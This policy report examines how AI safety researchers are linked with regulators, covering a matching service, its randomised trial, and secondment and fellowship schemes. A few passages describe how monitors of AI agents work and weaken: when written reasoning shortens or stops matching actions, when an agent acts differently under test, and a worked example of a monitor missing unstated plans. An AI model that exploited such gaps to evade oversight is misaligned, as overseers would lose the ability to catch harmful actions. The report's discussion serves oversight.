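# Linking AI safety researchers with regulators: how the schemes work and how to evaluate them

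## What it means to link AI safety researchers with regulators

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable AI models. To do this, they need to know what a model can do, how it fails, and whether a developer's account of its own safeguards is true. Most people with this technical knowledge work outside government, in universities, non-profit research groups and AI companies. Various schemes try to bring their knowledge to officials. Some introduce an official to a researcher for a single conversation, some lend a researcher to a government office for a year, and some seat researchers on a standing committee.

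A *link* is any arrangement that brings a researcher's technical knowledge to officials through personal contact, not publication alone. A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to demand information from AI developers, restrict their products or penalise them. Many links in this field are with public bodies that have none of these powers and so are not regulators in this sense.

### What safety research gives a regulator

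Technical AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Capability tests measure whether a model can do a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network or giving useful help with a biological weapon. Risk thresholds are the test scores above which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Researchers also check whether the evidence developers offer supports their safety claims.

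Methods for testing AI models are still new. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, had just spent about ten months at the US government's testing institute when he complained in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that each company made up its own version of red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), with no industry standard. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes the researcher Sayash Kapoor on a similar gap in tests of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Older tests of an agent booking a flight checked only whether it booked the right one, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. An official who is told that a model passed a test therefore needs to know what kind of test it was.

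Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. A low score on the public version could mean that the model lacks the ability being tested or that its safeguards made it refuse. Reich's institute, which had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

In late 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents involving their models, a regulatory question that depends heavily on this kind of expertise. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder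 to monitor.

A lawyer can handle much of that list, but the item on monitoring needs somebody who has built or attacked a monitor. Developers can watch an agent with software, often a second AI model, that reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flags anything suspicious. Monitoring gets harder if the written reasoning grows shorter or stops matching what the agent does, or if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. A company's reply may well contain figures, but an official without help cannot easily tell whether they are the right ones.

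Uuk also summarises an open letter from several campaigning organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which objects that the most demanding duties in EU law depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories' argument reflects their wish for strict enforcement, but the Commission seems to share some of their concern. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements alone.

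### Who regulates advanced AI in late 2026

Legislatures write the law. Ministries prepare policy, and some hold powers of their own. A state testing institute evaluates AI models and gives advice, but it cannot bind developers. Regulators apply the law to particular companies.

The European Commission's AI Office is the clearest example of a regulator of advanced AI. In 2025, the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and agents. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) explains that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The Office can also request technical documentation and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). etailment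 reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

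The UK AI Security Institute is a testing institute whose influence depends on other people's decisions. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, it lacks direct regulatory powers but contributes to regulatory regimes and works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In the documents they publish with new models, OpenAI and Anthropic have listed vulnerabilities that the institute found.

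CAISI has less of that influence. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models by agreement with their developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that month that it still had no permanent legal standing. By November, the Associated Press reported, it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told AP that the White House had informally become a second boss for its staff.

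The Commerce Department, which houses the center, by contrast acted as a regulator in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A government body should be called a regulator when it uses its power to restrict a developer's product, whatever the body's name.

Several US states now have binding laws as well. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A new unit under the state attorney general will lead enforcement in New York, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. Its investigators will presumably need technical help similar to that needed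 by their counterparts in Brussels.

These state powers may not last in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement among the federal attempts to override state AI laws. None of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would bar states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

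Many schemes that people describe as reaching regulators reach other bodies instead. Reich's institute was the obvious place in Washington for a safety researcher to go, yet Reich said that it made no rules and only gave information to policymakers who might. Its staff also stressed that it did not certify models as safe. Boaz, Oliver and Hopkins, in an OECD chapter on the use of research in policy, describe a British scheme that places academics in a parliamentary office and an American one that places fellows across all branches of the federal government. Neither is specifically for regulators. Such postings can still do good, but the host then has to pass the knowledge on to whichever body has the power to regulate.

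### Kinds of link, and some hard cases

| Kind of link | What it consists of | Who usually pays the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Pairing a particular official or office with a researcher whose expertise fits a stated need | The existing employer |
| Secondment | A fixed-term posting in government during which the researcher keeps the home employer | The home employer, sometimes with a contribution from government |
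| Placement fellowship | A programme that selects, trains and usually pays experts to work in a government office or think tank for a fixed term | The programme |
| Brokerage | Continuing work by an intermediary who finds, selects, translates and carries knowledge between researchers and officials | The existing employer; the broker holds a separate post |
| Expert panel | A group of outside experts whom a public body appoints to advise it under set terms | The existing employer, sometimes with a fee from the public body |

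These kinds of scheme overlap. A matching service becomes a broker if its staff stay in touch with both sides and rewrite findings for officials. The EU's Scientific Panel is an expert panel that advises the AI Office, but it also has an unusual legal right to issue warnings.

A placement fellowship that puts someone with AI expertise in a congressional office for a year is a link, because the fellow shares that expertise with legislators and their staff in person. It makes more sense to call the host a legislature than a regulator, and to judge the fellowship by its effect on bills and oversight. Congress would count as a regulator on a literal reading of "power to demand information", since its committees can subpoena company documents. But committees use that power to write laws and oversee agencies, and they cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

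An AI developer's employee on loan to a testing institute is a secondee as long as the company remains the employer, whether or not it has a stake in the work. US law lets outside organisations pay for people who become full-time federal employees, and Stanford lent Reich to the institute in this way. He called costing the government nothing one of his chief qualifications. Unlike Stanford, an AI company would have models awaiting tests, and its employee might end up examining the company's own product or a rival's unreleased one. Past ties alone can be enough to end an appointment. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI, although he had given up his Anthropic equity. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials were concerned about his connections to Anthropic.

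Reich's own posting is a difficult case for a different reason. He was plainly a secondee, but he told his audience that he was not a deeply technical safety researcher, so his posting was at best a weak way to bring technical knowledge into government.

In this report, a link requires two-way communication between researchers and officials. An expert panel counts because its members can question officials and hear what they need. Answering a public consultation is not enough on its own, since an official may or may not read the submission, much like a published paper. A link begins if the official calls the researcher to ask what a paragraph means. Boaz and colleagues instead group consultations and scientific advisory committees together, as formal ways for government to gather evidence.

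### The theory behind the schemes

The idea that researchers and officials need help connecting is older than AI policy. In 1979 the social scientist Nathan Caplan argued that they form two communities with different values, rewards and languages, and that this explains why governments use so little of the research available to them. In AI, for example, a researcher may spend months on a result and publish it with all its uncertainties, while an official may have a week to decide whether a company's answer is good enough.

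If the problem is a cultural gap, people who can bridge it are a reasonable remedy, but this theory only partly fits AI. Staff already move between the two groups. For example, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Developers also hold much of the data that researchers and officials would need, and introducing a researcher to an official does not give either of them access to an unreleased model.

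Also in 1979, the sociologist Carol Weiss listed seven meanings of "using" research, which later writers often reduce to three. In instrumental use, research shapes a particular decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials understand a problem, perhaps with no decision pending. In tactical use, officials cite it to support a position they have already taken. Weiss separated citing research as political ammunition from using a study to put off a decision, but the shorter list is enough for most purposes.

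Ideas about how to increase the use of research have changed over time. Boaz and colleagues borrow a distinction between linear, relational and systems models. In a linear model, researchers produce something, such as a report, and give it to officials who lack the knowledge it contains. In a relational model, knowledge moves both ways through networks, training and partnerships, so researchers also have to learn about policy. A systems model also includes the organisations and incentives around those relationships.

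The three mapped more than 500 organisations across many policy fields and found that most activity and investment still goes into linear work. Relational work is newer and growing, but its growth is weak evidence that it works, because they report that few of the schemes have been evaluated. They also did not study AI regulators, who work with confidential company data and have few independent specialists to call on.

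### The results chain

For a link to improve regulation, five things have to happen in order: contact, understanding, use, a changed decision and a better outcome. The Commission's question about monitoring can serve as an example, with invented people and figures.

1. Contact. An AI Office official is reading a provider's reply about its monitoring. A matching service finds a researcher who tests monitors, and the two talk for an hour.
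2. Understanding. The provider claims that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions. The researcher notices that the company tested only cases in which the agent wrote out its plan, and estimates a catch rate of 60% where it did not. If half of real cases are of that kind, the overall rate is 77.5% (half of 95 plus half of 60). Misses go up from 5 in 100 to more than 22.
3. Use. The official sends a further request for the catch rate without written plans, for the old model and the new one.
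4. Changed decision. The answer confirms the researcher's suspicion, and the AI Office orders the provider to add a safeguard. Without the conversation it would have accepted the 95% and closed the file.
5. Better outcome. The safeguard stops an agent that would otherwise have broken into a hospital's network.

The further request in step 3 is instrumental use. If the official instead closed this file as planned but from then on asked for fresh monitoring tests with every new model, that would be conceptual use. Its effect on decisions might appear only years later, in a file with no visible connection to the conversation. If the Office had already decided to demand the safeguard and only quoted the researcher to defend that decision, the use would be tactical, and steps 1 to 3 would have happened without step 4.

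Losses accumulate quickly along the chain. If each step led to the next half the time, a hundred contacts would yield about six better outcomes (100 × 0.5⁴). Nobody knows the real rates for AI, and they surely differ by step and by regulator. The chain also somewhat undervalues researchers who confirm that an official's planned decision was right. This doesn't change the decision, but the official may act sooner or with better reasons.

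The export controls on Mythos and Fable seem to be a real case in which technical evidence reached the government but did not change a decision. Transformer reports that CAISI's director was briefed on the model's capabilities and that his office apparently tested it days before it went offline. The tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which the magazine attributes to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in an account that rests partly on unnamed sources. CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and was part of the department that formally made the decision.

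## Matching researchers with officials on request

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC) is one of the few services matching officials with researchers on request that have been rigorously tested. A team at Pennsylvania State University runs it for American legislators who work on child and family policy. Its leaders, Max Crowley and Taylor Scott, wanted something that a typical scientist could fit around a job, because full-time policy fellowships take only a handful of scientists a year (*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023).

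The RPC offers good evidence on whether introducing officials to researchers has effects that sending them documents does not, although it serves legislators' staff rather than regulators and its subject is far from AI.

### From an office's question to a meeting

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), divide the RPC's work into seven steps:

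1. A policy associate, an RPC employee with experience of legislative work, asks an office's staff what they want to achieve in the coming session.
2. RPC staff recruit researchers whose expertise fits those goals into a "rapid response network" and catalogue what each of them knows.
3. They train the researchers in how Congress works, how to explain findings to staffers and how to stay within lobbying law.
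4. The associate interviews the office again, this time about its immediate needs, and matches it with a small team from the network.
5. Researchers and staffers meet, with RPC staff present.
6. Straight afterwards, they settle the goals, the timetable and who will follow up.
7. The office sends further requests as its work goes on, and the network answers them.

RPC staff find out what an office needs before they choose researchers. A staffer drafting a bill on child abuse, for example, might want to know which prevention programmes have reduced it. RPC staff then look for people who have studied those programmes. They also consider who has time, who has taken part before and who has done research in the member's state.

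Offices can ask for a short brief, a factsheet, a speaker, a witness for a hearing or comments on draft legislation. Researchers sometimes supply wording for the bill itself. The RPC lets them discuss the evidence on several policy options but not press for a particular bill.

The first pilot took place in the 114th Congress (2015 to 2017). *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that it matched researchers with ten congressional offices and produced 79 requests for evidence. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) says that it lasted 230 days and concentrated on criminal justice. Of the requests, 37% were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem and 23% were for summaries of evidence on its causes.

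About 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering the 79 requests, or 3.6 hours per request. Scott and colleagues put the cost at about $1,600 per office and $444 per request. These figures are hard to reconcile, because ten offices at $1,600 come to $16,000, or only about $200 per request. The $444 figure probably includes costs that the $1,600 figure leaves out. The researchers also volunteered their time, which would be worth another $365 per request at an assumed $100 an hour.

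The pilot showed that congressional staff will use such a service. It had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the ten offices used more research than they would have anyway. Crowley and Scott acknowledge this in *Issues in Science and Technology* and say it is why they ran a larger study.

### The trial in the 116th Congress

The larger study began in 2019 with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Crowley and Scott's team randomised offices and researchers separately so that it could measure effects on both. According to MedPath's *Evaluation of the Research to Policy Collaboration Model*, a copy of the trial's registration, 48 offices and 151 researchers received the RPC, while the other 48 offices and 75 researchers did not.

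RPC staff sent the control offices publicly available research material, such as policy briefs, but did not introduce them to researchers. The control researchers got standard training materials on working with policymakers. This makes the trial a harder and more useful test than a comparison with groups that received nothing, because any difference between the offices should come from the personal service and not from the documents.

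The team surveyed staffers at the start and again about six months later. It also read the bills each office introduced in the six months after the programme began in April 2019 and coded those on children and families for signs of research.

| Outcome | Offices or researchers with the RPC, compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Value staffers place on conceptual use | 7% higher (p = 0.04) |
| Value staffers place on instrumental use | No significant difference (p = 0.77) |
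| Value staffers place on tactical use | No significant difference (p = 0.36) |
| Offices introducing any child and family bill | No difference |
| Offices introducing such a bill with research language | 23.3% more |
| Offices introducing such a bill without research language | 20.8% fewer |
| Researchers' knowledge of lobbying rules | Rose with the RPC, fell among controls |
| Researchers' belief that policy work improves their research | Rose with the RPC, fell among controls |
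| Researchers' contact with policymakers | No significant change with the RPC, fell among controls |

The offices introduced 405 child and family bills in those six months, and 108 of them contained research language. Both groups were about equally likely to introduce such a bill, so the RPC seems to have changed what staffers wrote rather than how active they were. The two groups had not differed in their use of research language in the six months before the trial.

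Crowley and colleagues do not make clear whether "23.3% more" means percentage points or a relative increase. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the groups were equal in size, a gap of 23.3 percentage points would mean that about 77% of RPC offices did so, compared with 54% of controls. A relative increase would mean about 72% compared with 58%. With about 46 offices in each group, the wider gap would be statistically significant in a simple test (p of about 0.02), but the narrower one would not (p of about 0.17). Crowley and Scott call the difference significant in Issues in Science and Technology, so the figure is probably in percentage points.

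Researchers in the RPC kept up their contact with policymakers, without clearly increasing it, while the control group's contact fell during what the team describes as a discouraging period for scientists in Washington. That could still be a benefit, since a matching service needs researchers who keep responding. Scott and colleagues report that scholars of colour accounted for many of the gains.

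### How much weight the result can bear

The 7% increase is in how valuable staffers considered research for conceptual use, not in how much they used it. They rated its value for each purpose on a five-point scale, so if control offices averaged 4, the increase is a little over a quarter of a point. A staffer can rate research highly without reading any. The trial's registration also includes a survey question on how often staff had used research in the past three months, but Crowley and colleagues do not give the answers in their main results.

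That figure is also one of three from the same survey, and the other two showed no significant effect. With three independent tests at the usual 5% level, chance produces at least one "significant" result 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A simple correction would divide 0.05 by three and require a p-value below 0.017, but the p-value here was 0.04. Crowley and colleagues describe no such correction in their main text. Scott and colleagues later summarised the trial as finding a rise of over 7% in offices' "value for scientific evidence", which is broader than the finding for conceptual use alone.

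The risk of a false positive grows with the number of outcomes tested. MedPath lists twelve primary outcomes for the trial. With twelve independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%, but this is only a rough guide because outcomes from the same people are rarely independent. The twelve include changes in where staffers get their evidence, how often they meet researchers and how often members cite research in public statements. None of these appears in the paper's main results.

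The analysis also changed in other ways between registration and publication. The team had planned to follow the offices for about a year and model how much research language each used. The paper covers six months and models whether an office introduced at least one bill with such language. A statistical analysis plan filed under the same registration, *Evaluation of the Research to Policy Collaboration Model* (2021), is dated 16 September 2021, seven months after the paper came out, though an earlier version may exist. All of this could have innocent explanations, such as a wish to publish early results, but readers cannot be sure that the team chose its headline measures before it saw the data.

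The coders counted calls for new research as research language, along with references to studies, statistics and peer-reviewed papers, so a bill that only ordered an agency to commission a study could count. The service could also raise the measure directly, because RPC researchers sometimes reviewed draft bills or supplied wording, and a researcher who helps to write a bill will probably put some research in it. The result shows that offices accepted the help, which is a form of use, but it is weaker evidence that a member supported a different policy because of what the research found.

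Most bills never become law, and the trial did not track whether these did. Crowley and Scott argue that the language matters anyway. They cite a review of thirty years of federal bills on behavioural health, in which bills that referred to scientific evidence were over three times more likely to pass. This is a correlation, and it could plausibly arise because well-staffed offices with serious plans both cite more research and pass more bills, in which case adding a citation to a weak bill may not improve its chances.

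The paper may understate the RPC's effect because of a weakness in its design. Members of Congress draft and sponsor bills together, so control offices could have picked up research language from colleagues in the programme, which would shrink the measured difference.

The trial gives moderate evidence that matching increases the use of research in draft legislation, at least among offices that have already agreed to take part. It gives weak evidence of a change in attitudes and none about the later stages of the results chain, decisions and outcomes. The RPC's developers also ran the trial and analysed the data, so a replication by another team would be very valuable.

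### What happened in the meetings

For a separate study of the programme, *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, Guillot-Wright and Oliver interviewed 17 policymakers, 23 researchers and five RPC staff, many of them more than once. Guillot-Wright also moved to the Washington area and sat in on 24 of the "Hill Day" meetings between researchers and staffers.

Both sides mostly liked the programme. Staffers valued quick access to reliable research, including papers behind paywalls, and researchers found the staffers better informed than they had expected. But many staffers described the meetings as overwhelming or confusing, because the RPC brought too many researchers to them. Some could not tell how the RPC differed from the Congressional Research Service, which already answers their research questions for free.

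Matching often went wrong for ordinary reasons. Staffers cancelled or forgot, and sometimes the office sent the wrong person because it did not know the topic in advance. One researcher prepared certain subjects and complained that most people wanted to discuss others. RPC staff gave another researcher only seven days' notice of meetings that then did not seem urgent.

The programme reduced its training over time from six compulsory sessions to five recorded videos and one in-person preparation meeting. A staff member said that most researchers did not watch the videos. Researchers who skipped the training felt about as well prepared as those who took it, although more confident researchers may have been more likely to skip it. Researchers and staff agreed that the preparation meeting was the most useful part.

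Most importantly, Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no evidence that researchers and staffers formed the lasting relationships that the programme was meant to create. Instead, the offices formed relationships with the RPC's staff, who led the meetings, sent the emails and passed on the documents. Researchers who wrote briefs often never learned what became of them, and one wondered whether the work "disappears into the ether of the Hill."

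So a programme designed to introduce people and step back had become a broker. That may be fine, since a busy staffer can keep up with one helpful contact more easily than with thirty professors, and a single conversation may be enough for many questions. But it changes what a funder is paying for. If officials' relationships are with the RPC's staff rather than with researchers, the link will probably last only while those staff are funded.

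Guillot-Wright and Oliver also report that staffers' overall attitudes to evidence did not change, which seems to conflict with the 7% rise in the trial. Both findings could be right, because 17 policymakers are too few to reveal a shift of a quarter of a point. Politeness may also explain some of the rise, since staffers who had received months of friendly help knew what the RPC hoped to hear. Politeness would not affect the bill result, so that result is better evidence that the programme had an effect.

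This study is only partly independent, though Scott and colleagues call it independent. Guillot-Wright and Oliver had no part in designing or running the programme, but both are co-authors of the trial paper, and the RPC drew in part on an earlier review by Oliver. The two were willing to report unwelcome findings, which counts in their favour.

### From Congress to the states

Hoelscher and colleagues, a team of public health researchers, adapted the RPC for the 2021 session of the Texas legislature. They emailed 68 legislative offices up to four times each, and 21 joined. They matched these offices with 45 researchers on four criteria: the legislator's district, the researcher's expertise in the office's priorities, the researcher's free time, and how active the researcher had been in the network. People who were interested but too busy for a match became "resource" members, whom the team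 could call on for single questions.

The Texas legislature meets for only 140 days every two years and usually receives 7,000 or more bills in that time. This left little time for two of the seven steps, the rapid-response meetings and the planning after them. The pandemic also moved the meetings online. Crowley and colleagues describe Texas as a successful replication, but Hoelscher and colleagues conclude only that the adaptation is feasible. The survey results they present come from before the matching began, so they cannot show whether it had an effect.

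The Penn State team is running a trial in 30 state legislatures (registration number NCT06856148) that should provide better evidence. It focuses on laws to prevent drug and alcohol misuse. According to Penn State's *Building the Science of Evidence-Informed Prevention Policy*, 15 legislatures receive the RPC and 15 serve as controls. Because the team assigns whole legislatures, colleagues who write bills together are in the same group, so borrowed language is much less of a problem than it was in Congress.

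The new trial is also more focused. According to MedPath's *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use in State Policy*, it has one primary outcome, the use of research in bills. The team will measure this before the programme, at its end and six months later. It expects more than 5,000 relevant bills and will study 150 of them closely to see what purpose the research serves in each. It will also survey about 300 officials on their contact with researchers and their awareness of prevention science.

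Control legislatures again receive publicly available material on request. BiotechHunter's *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use in State Policy* gives April 2023 as the trial's start and March 2027 as its planned end. Clinical Trials Finder's page of the same title still listed the trial as recruiting in mid-2026.

Thirty legislatures is a small sample for a randomised study, however many officials and bills they contain, so this trial could miss a moderate effect. The main outcome is still the wording of bills that may never pass, and the same team is again testing its own programme. But if the effect on research language appears again under the stronger design, it will be much harder to attribute to chance.

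### Matching for an AI regulator

The RPC would transfer most easily to legislators who work on AI. A congressional staffer drafting amendments to the FRONTIER Act, like one drafting a bill on child abuse, wants to know what causes a problem and which remedies have worked, and a researcher can answer from published studies. But child abuse prevention has decades of trials behind it, while much of the research on AI safeguards is recent and untested in practice, so even a well-matched researcher would sometimes have to tell the staffer that nobody knows.

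Matching is harder with a regulator than with Congress, where the RPC could approach hundreds of offices and work with those that agreed. The European Commission has one AI Office, and New York has one new enforcement unit. If the head of such a body is not interested, there is no other office to approach. But a policy associate who serves a single regulator could learn its work far better than one who works with dozens of congressional offices. She could know which official handles monitoring, when a decision is due and what the last researcher told the regulator's staff.

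Confidentiality would disrupt the process most. When a congressional office has a question, RPC staff send it to 10 to 50 researchers and combine the replies. An AI Office official checking a company's claims about its monitoring could not do this, because the email alone might reveal whom the Office was investigating and what it suspected.

The official could remove the details and ask something general, such as how to test a monitor when an agent does not write out its plan. That question would be safe to send to a wide network. The answer might suggest a good follow-up question for the company, but it would not tell the official whether the figures in the company's file are sound. To judge that, a researcher has to see the file, and the regulator has to clear the researcher first. A matching service for a regulator would therefore need a list of people who had already been cleared, because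 a clearance that takes two months can't help with a decision due in one week. The RPC never needed such a list.

Such a list is hard to fill because there are few experts. Suppose, for illustration, that forty people could judge a particular kind of monitor. If twenty work for AI developers and ten more receive grants or consulting fees from one, ten remain. Some of those will be busy, and others will be hoping for a job at the company in question. For the RPC, Hoelscher and colleagues matched on location, expertise, time and activity. Their criteria did not include conflicts of interest, which an AI regulator would have to rank near the top.

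Some of the most useful knowledge is inside AI companies, so a matching service should not exclude everyone with a tie to a developer. Eligibility should depend on the question. Company researchers could answer general questions about how monitors fail if they declared their employer, but only people with no stake in a company or its competitors should see that company's confidential files. The White House's removal of Collin Burns from CAISI suggests that some governments will be stricter, and a service that ignored such concerns could lose its client over one bad match.

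Experts who qualify would also receive many requests, perhaps from several governments at once. Scott and colleagues ran 23 small experiments on keeping researchers involved in the RPC and found that an online platform produced about as many responses as email. Digital badges for active members were unpopular, but academics welcomed a formal award they could list on a CV. Safety researchers at non-profits may care less about their CVs, so payment would probably work better for them. It would also be fairer if the regulator were asking for days of work on a file rather than an hour's conversation.

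Researchers in the RPC were frustrated that they never heard what happened to their work. A regulator could tell them even less, since it may be unable to reveal that an investigation exists. But it could report back once a case is public, and in the meantime tell the researcher whether the answer addressed the question. An associate who records each reply would also have the official's own account of how the advice was used, which Crowley and Scott's team did not report for Congress.

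## Secondments and placement fellowships

A matching service works poorly when a regulator's question concerns a confidential file, because the regulator must first clear the outside researcher. A posting avoids much of this problem by making her a member of the office for several months or more. She works under the office's rules and can see what her colleagues are dealing with before anyone thinks to ask her about it. But another organisation often pays her salary and may have an interest in what the office decides.

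### From selection to return

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a 12-month, part-time secondment scheme called the DSIT Fellowship. Applicants need a UK employer and a tie to one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society or the trade association techUK. They pick placements from a list and write up to 300 words on why they are suitable. Host teams then hold a "matching conversation" with candidates, and DSIT chooses the cohort based largely on these conversations.

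The list is only a starting point, since the fellow and the host team design the work together. The home employer keeps paying the fellow, and DSIT reimburses the employer up to the civil service rate for an equivalent job. A university may lose little by this, but an AI company whose researcher earns three times that rate would have to cover two-thirds of her pay for the days she spends on the fellowship.

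DSIT planned to start its fourth cohort in autumn 2026 with eight AI placements, including one for a "Frontier AI Fellow" and two on copyright. DSIT is a ministry, so its fellows mostly help people who write policy rather than people who enforce rules against developers. For the previous cohort, DSIT (2025) advertised a placement in its Regulatory Innovation Office, which works with regulators to speed up approvals. The office wanted somebody to build AI tools for regulators, not to help them regulate AI.

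The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, runs a placement fellowship for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, candidates answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Those selected train part-time from January to March, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write for it. In April and May they decide which offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, but each host decides whether to make an offer.

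Horizon pays fellows once they start work in the summer. Most will get $130,000 for 12 months, with a possible second term. The host supervises and directs all their work. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks, so their knowledge reaches officials only if officials listen to the think tank.

American researchers can also go on loan directly from their employer to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon uses the same law to pay its fellows in government.

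Rob Reich's loan from Stanford to the US AI Safety Institute appears to have been of this kind, although he did not name the law. It ran from April 2024 to January 2025, during his sabbatical, and cost the government nothing. He seriously considered staying on, but left partly because he wanted time for other projects before he went back to teaching, and partly because he did not know what the new administration would do with the institute.

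Governments sometimes pay for secondments. When Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

| | DSIT Fellowship | Horizon Fellowship | Loan to a US agency |
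|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the host | The applicant picks from a list, then DSIT and the host team select | The fellow approaches hosts, and hosts make offers | The agency and the home employer agree on it |
| Who pays | The home employer, which DSIT reimburses up to civil service rates | Horizon, from donations | The home employer, sometimes with reimbursement |
| Who directs the work | The host team, after designing the work with the fellow | The host | The agency |
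| Length | 12 months, part-time | 6 or 12 months, full-time, with a second term possible after 12 | Varies; Reich served about ten months, full-time |
| Usual next step | Back to the home employer | A job in government or policy | Back to the home employer |

Security checks partly determine what a fellow may read. DSIT's fellows must pass background checks before they start and follow the Civil Service Code, the rules of conduct for British officials. In the United States, requirements vary by office. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says most people on its federal fellowship go through a background screening but don't receive a security clearance.

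A security clearance covers state secrets, but a developer's incident report is usually a commercial secret, so a regulator needs separate rules about who can open it. DSIT's published answers to applicants' questions do not cover access to company files or limits on later jobs. Both issues matter more when the fellow is part-time. Keri Wong, a psychologist at University College London and a past fellow, enjoyed having "one foot in academia and one in government," but a fellow from an AI company could read a rival's file one day and work with her own product team the next.

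Placement can also be slow. Applicants who met Horizon's August 2026 deadline would start nine months to a year later, and AI testing can change a lot in that time. Horizon has a quicker scheme for executive branch offices that work on AI security. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, reports that the scheme seeks people who can contribute from the first day and prefers those who already have a clearance. It pays $170,000 to over $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows.

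These salaries are hard to reconcile with Horizon's original approach. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, argued in 2023 against paying so much that the fellowship would attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy). Most fellows then earned $105,000. Higher pay makes sense if the government needs experienced people immediately, but it probably does less to start careers in public service.

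The schemes also have different aims for what fellows do afterwards. DSIT expects its fellows to take what they have learned back to their employers. Horizon wants its fellows to stay in policy or government, and says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles there. A fellow who stays is useful to government for longer, but her technical knowledge will become outdated unless she keeps up with research. A secondee who returns to the laboratory keeps her knowledge current, but the government office then has to find somebody else or hope she is still willing to advise it.

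### What a posting adds to a briefing

Officials who work through problems with an experienced researcher can pick up some of her *tacit knowledge*, skill that people can use without being able to write all of it down. After running many model evaluations, she may notice that a score looks suspiciously clean, or guess which setting a company changed to get it. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* gives an example from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, where seconded academics helped an in-house research unit develop new training in interviewing and other qualitative methods.

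A seconded researcher may also notice questions that officials would miss. A matching service can only answer the questions it is asked, and an official with no technical training may see nothing to ask about in a company's claims about its monitoring. This is probably the best argument for a posting at a regulator, whose staff may have to judge many such claims without knowing which are doubtful.

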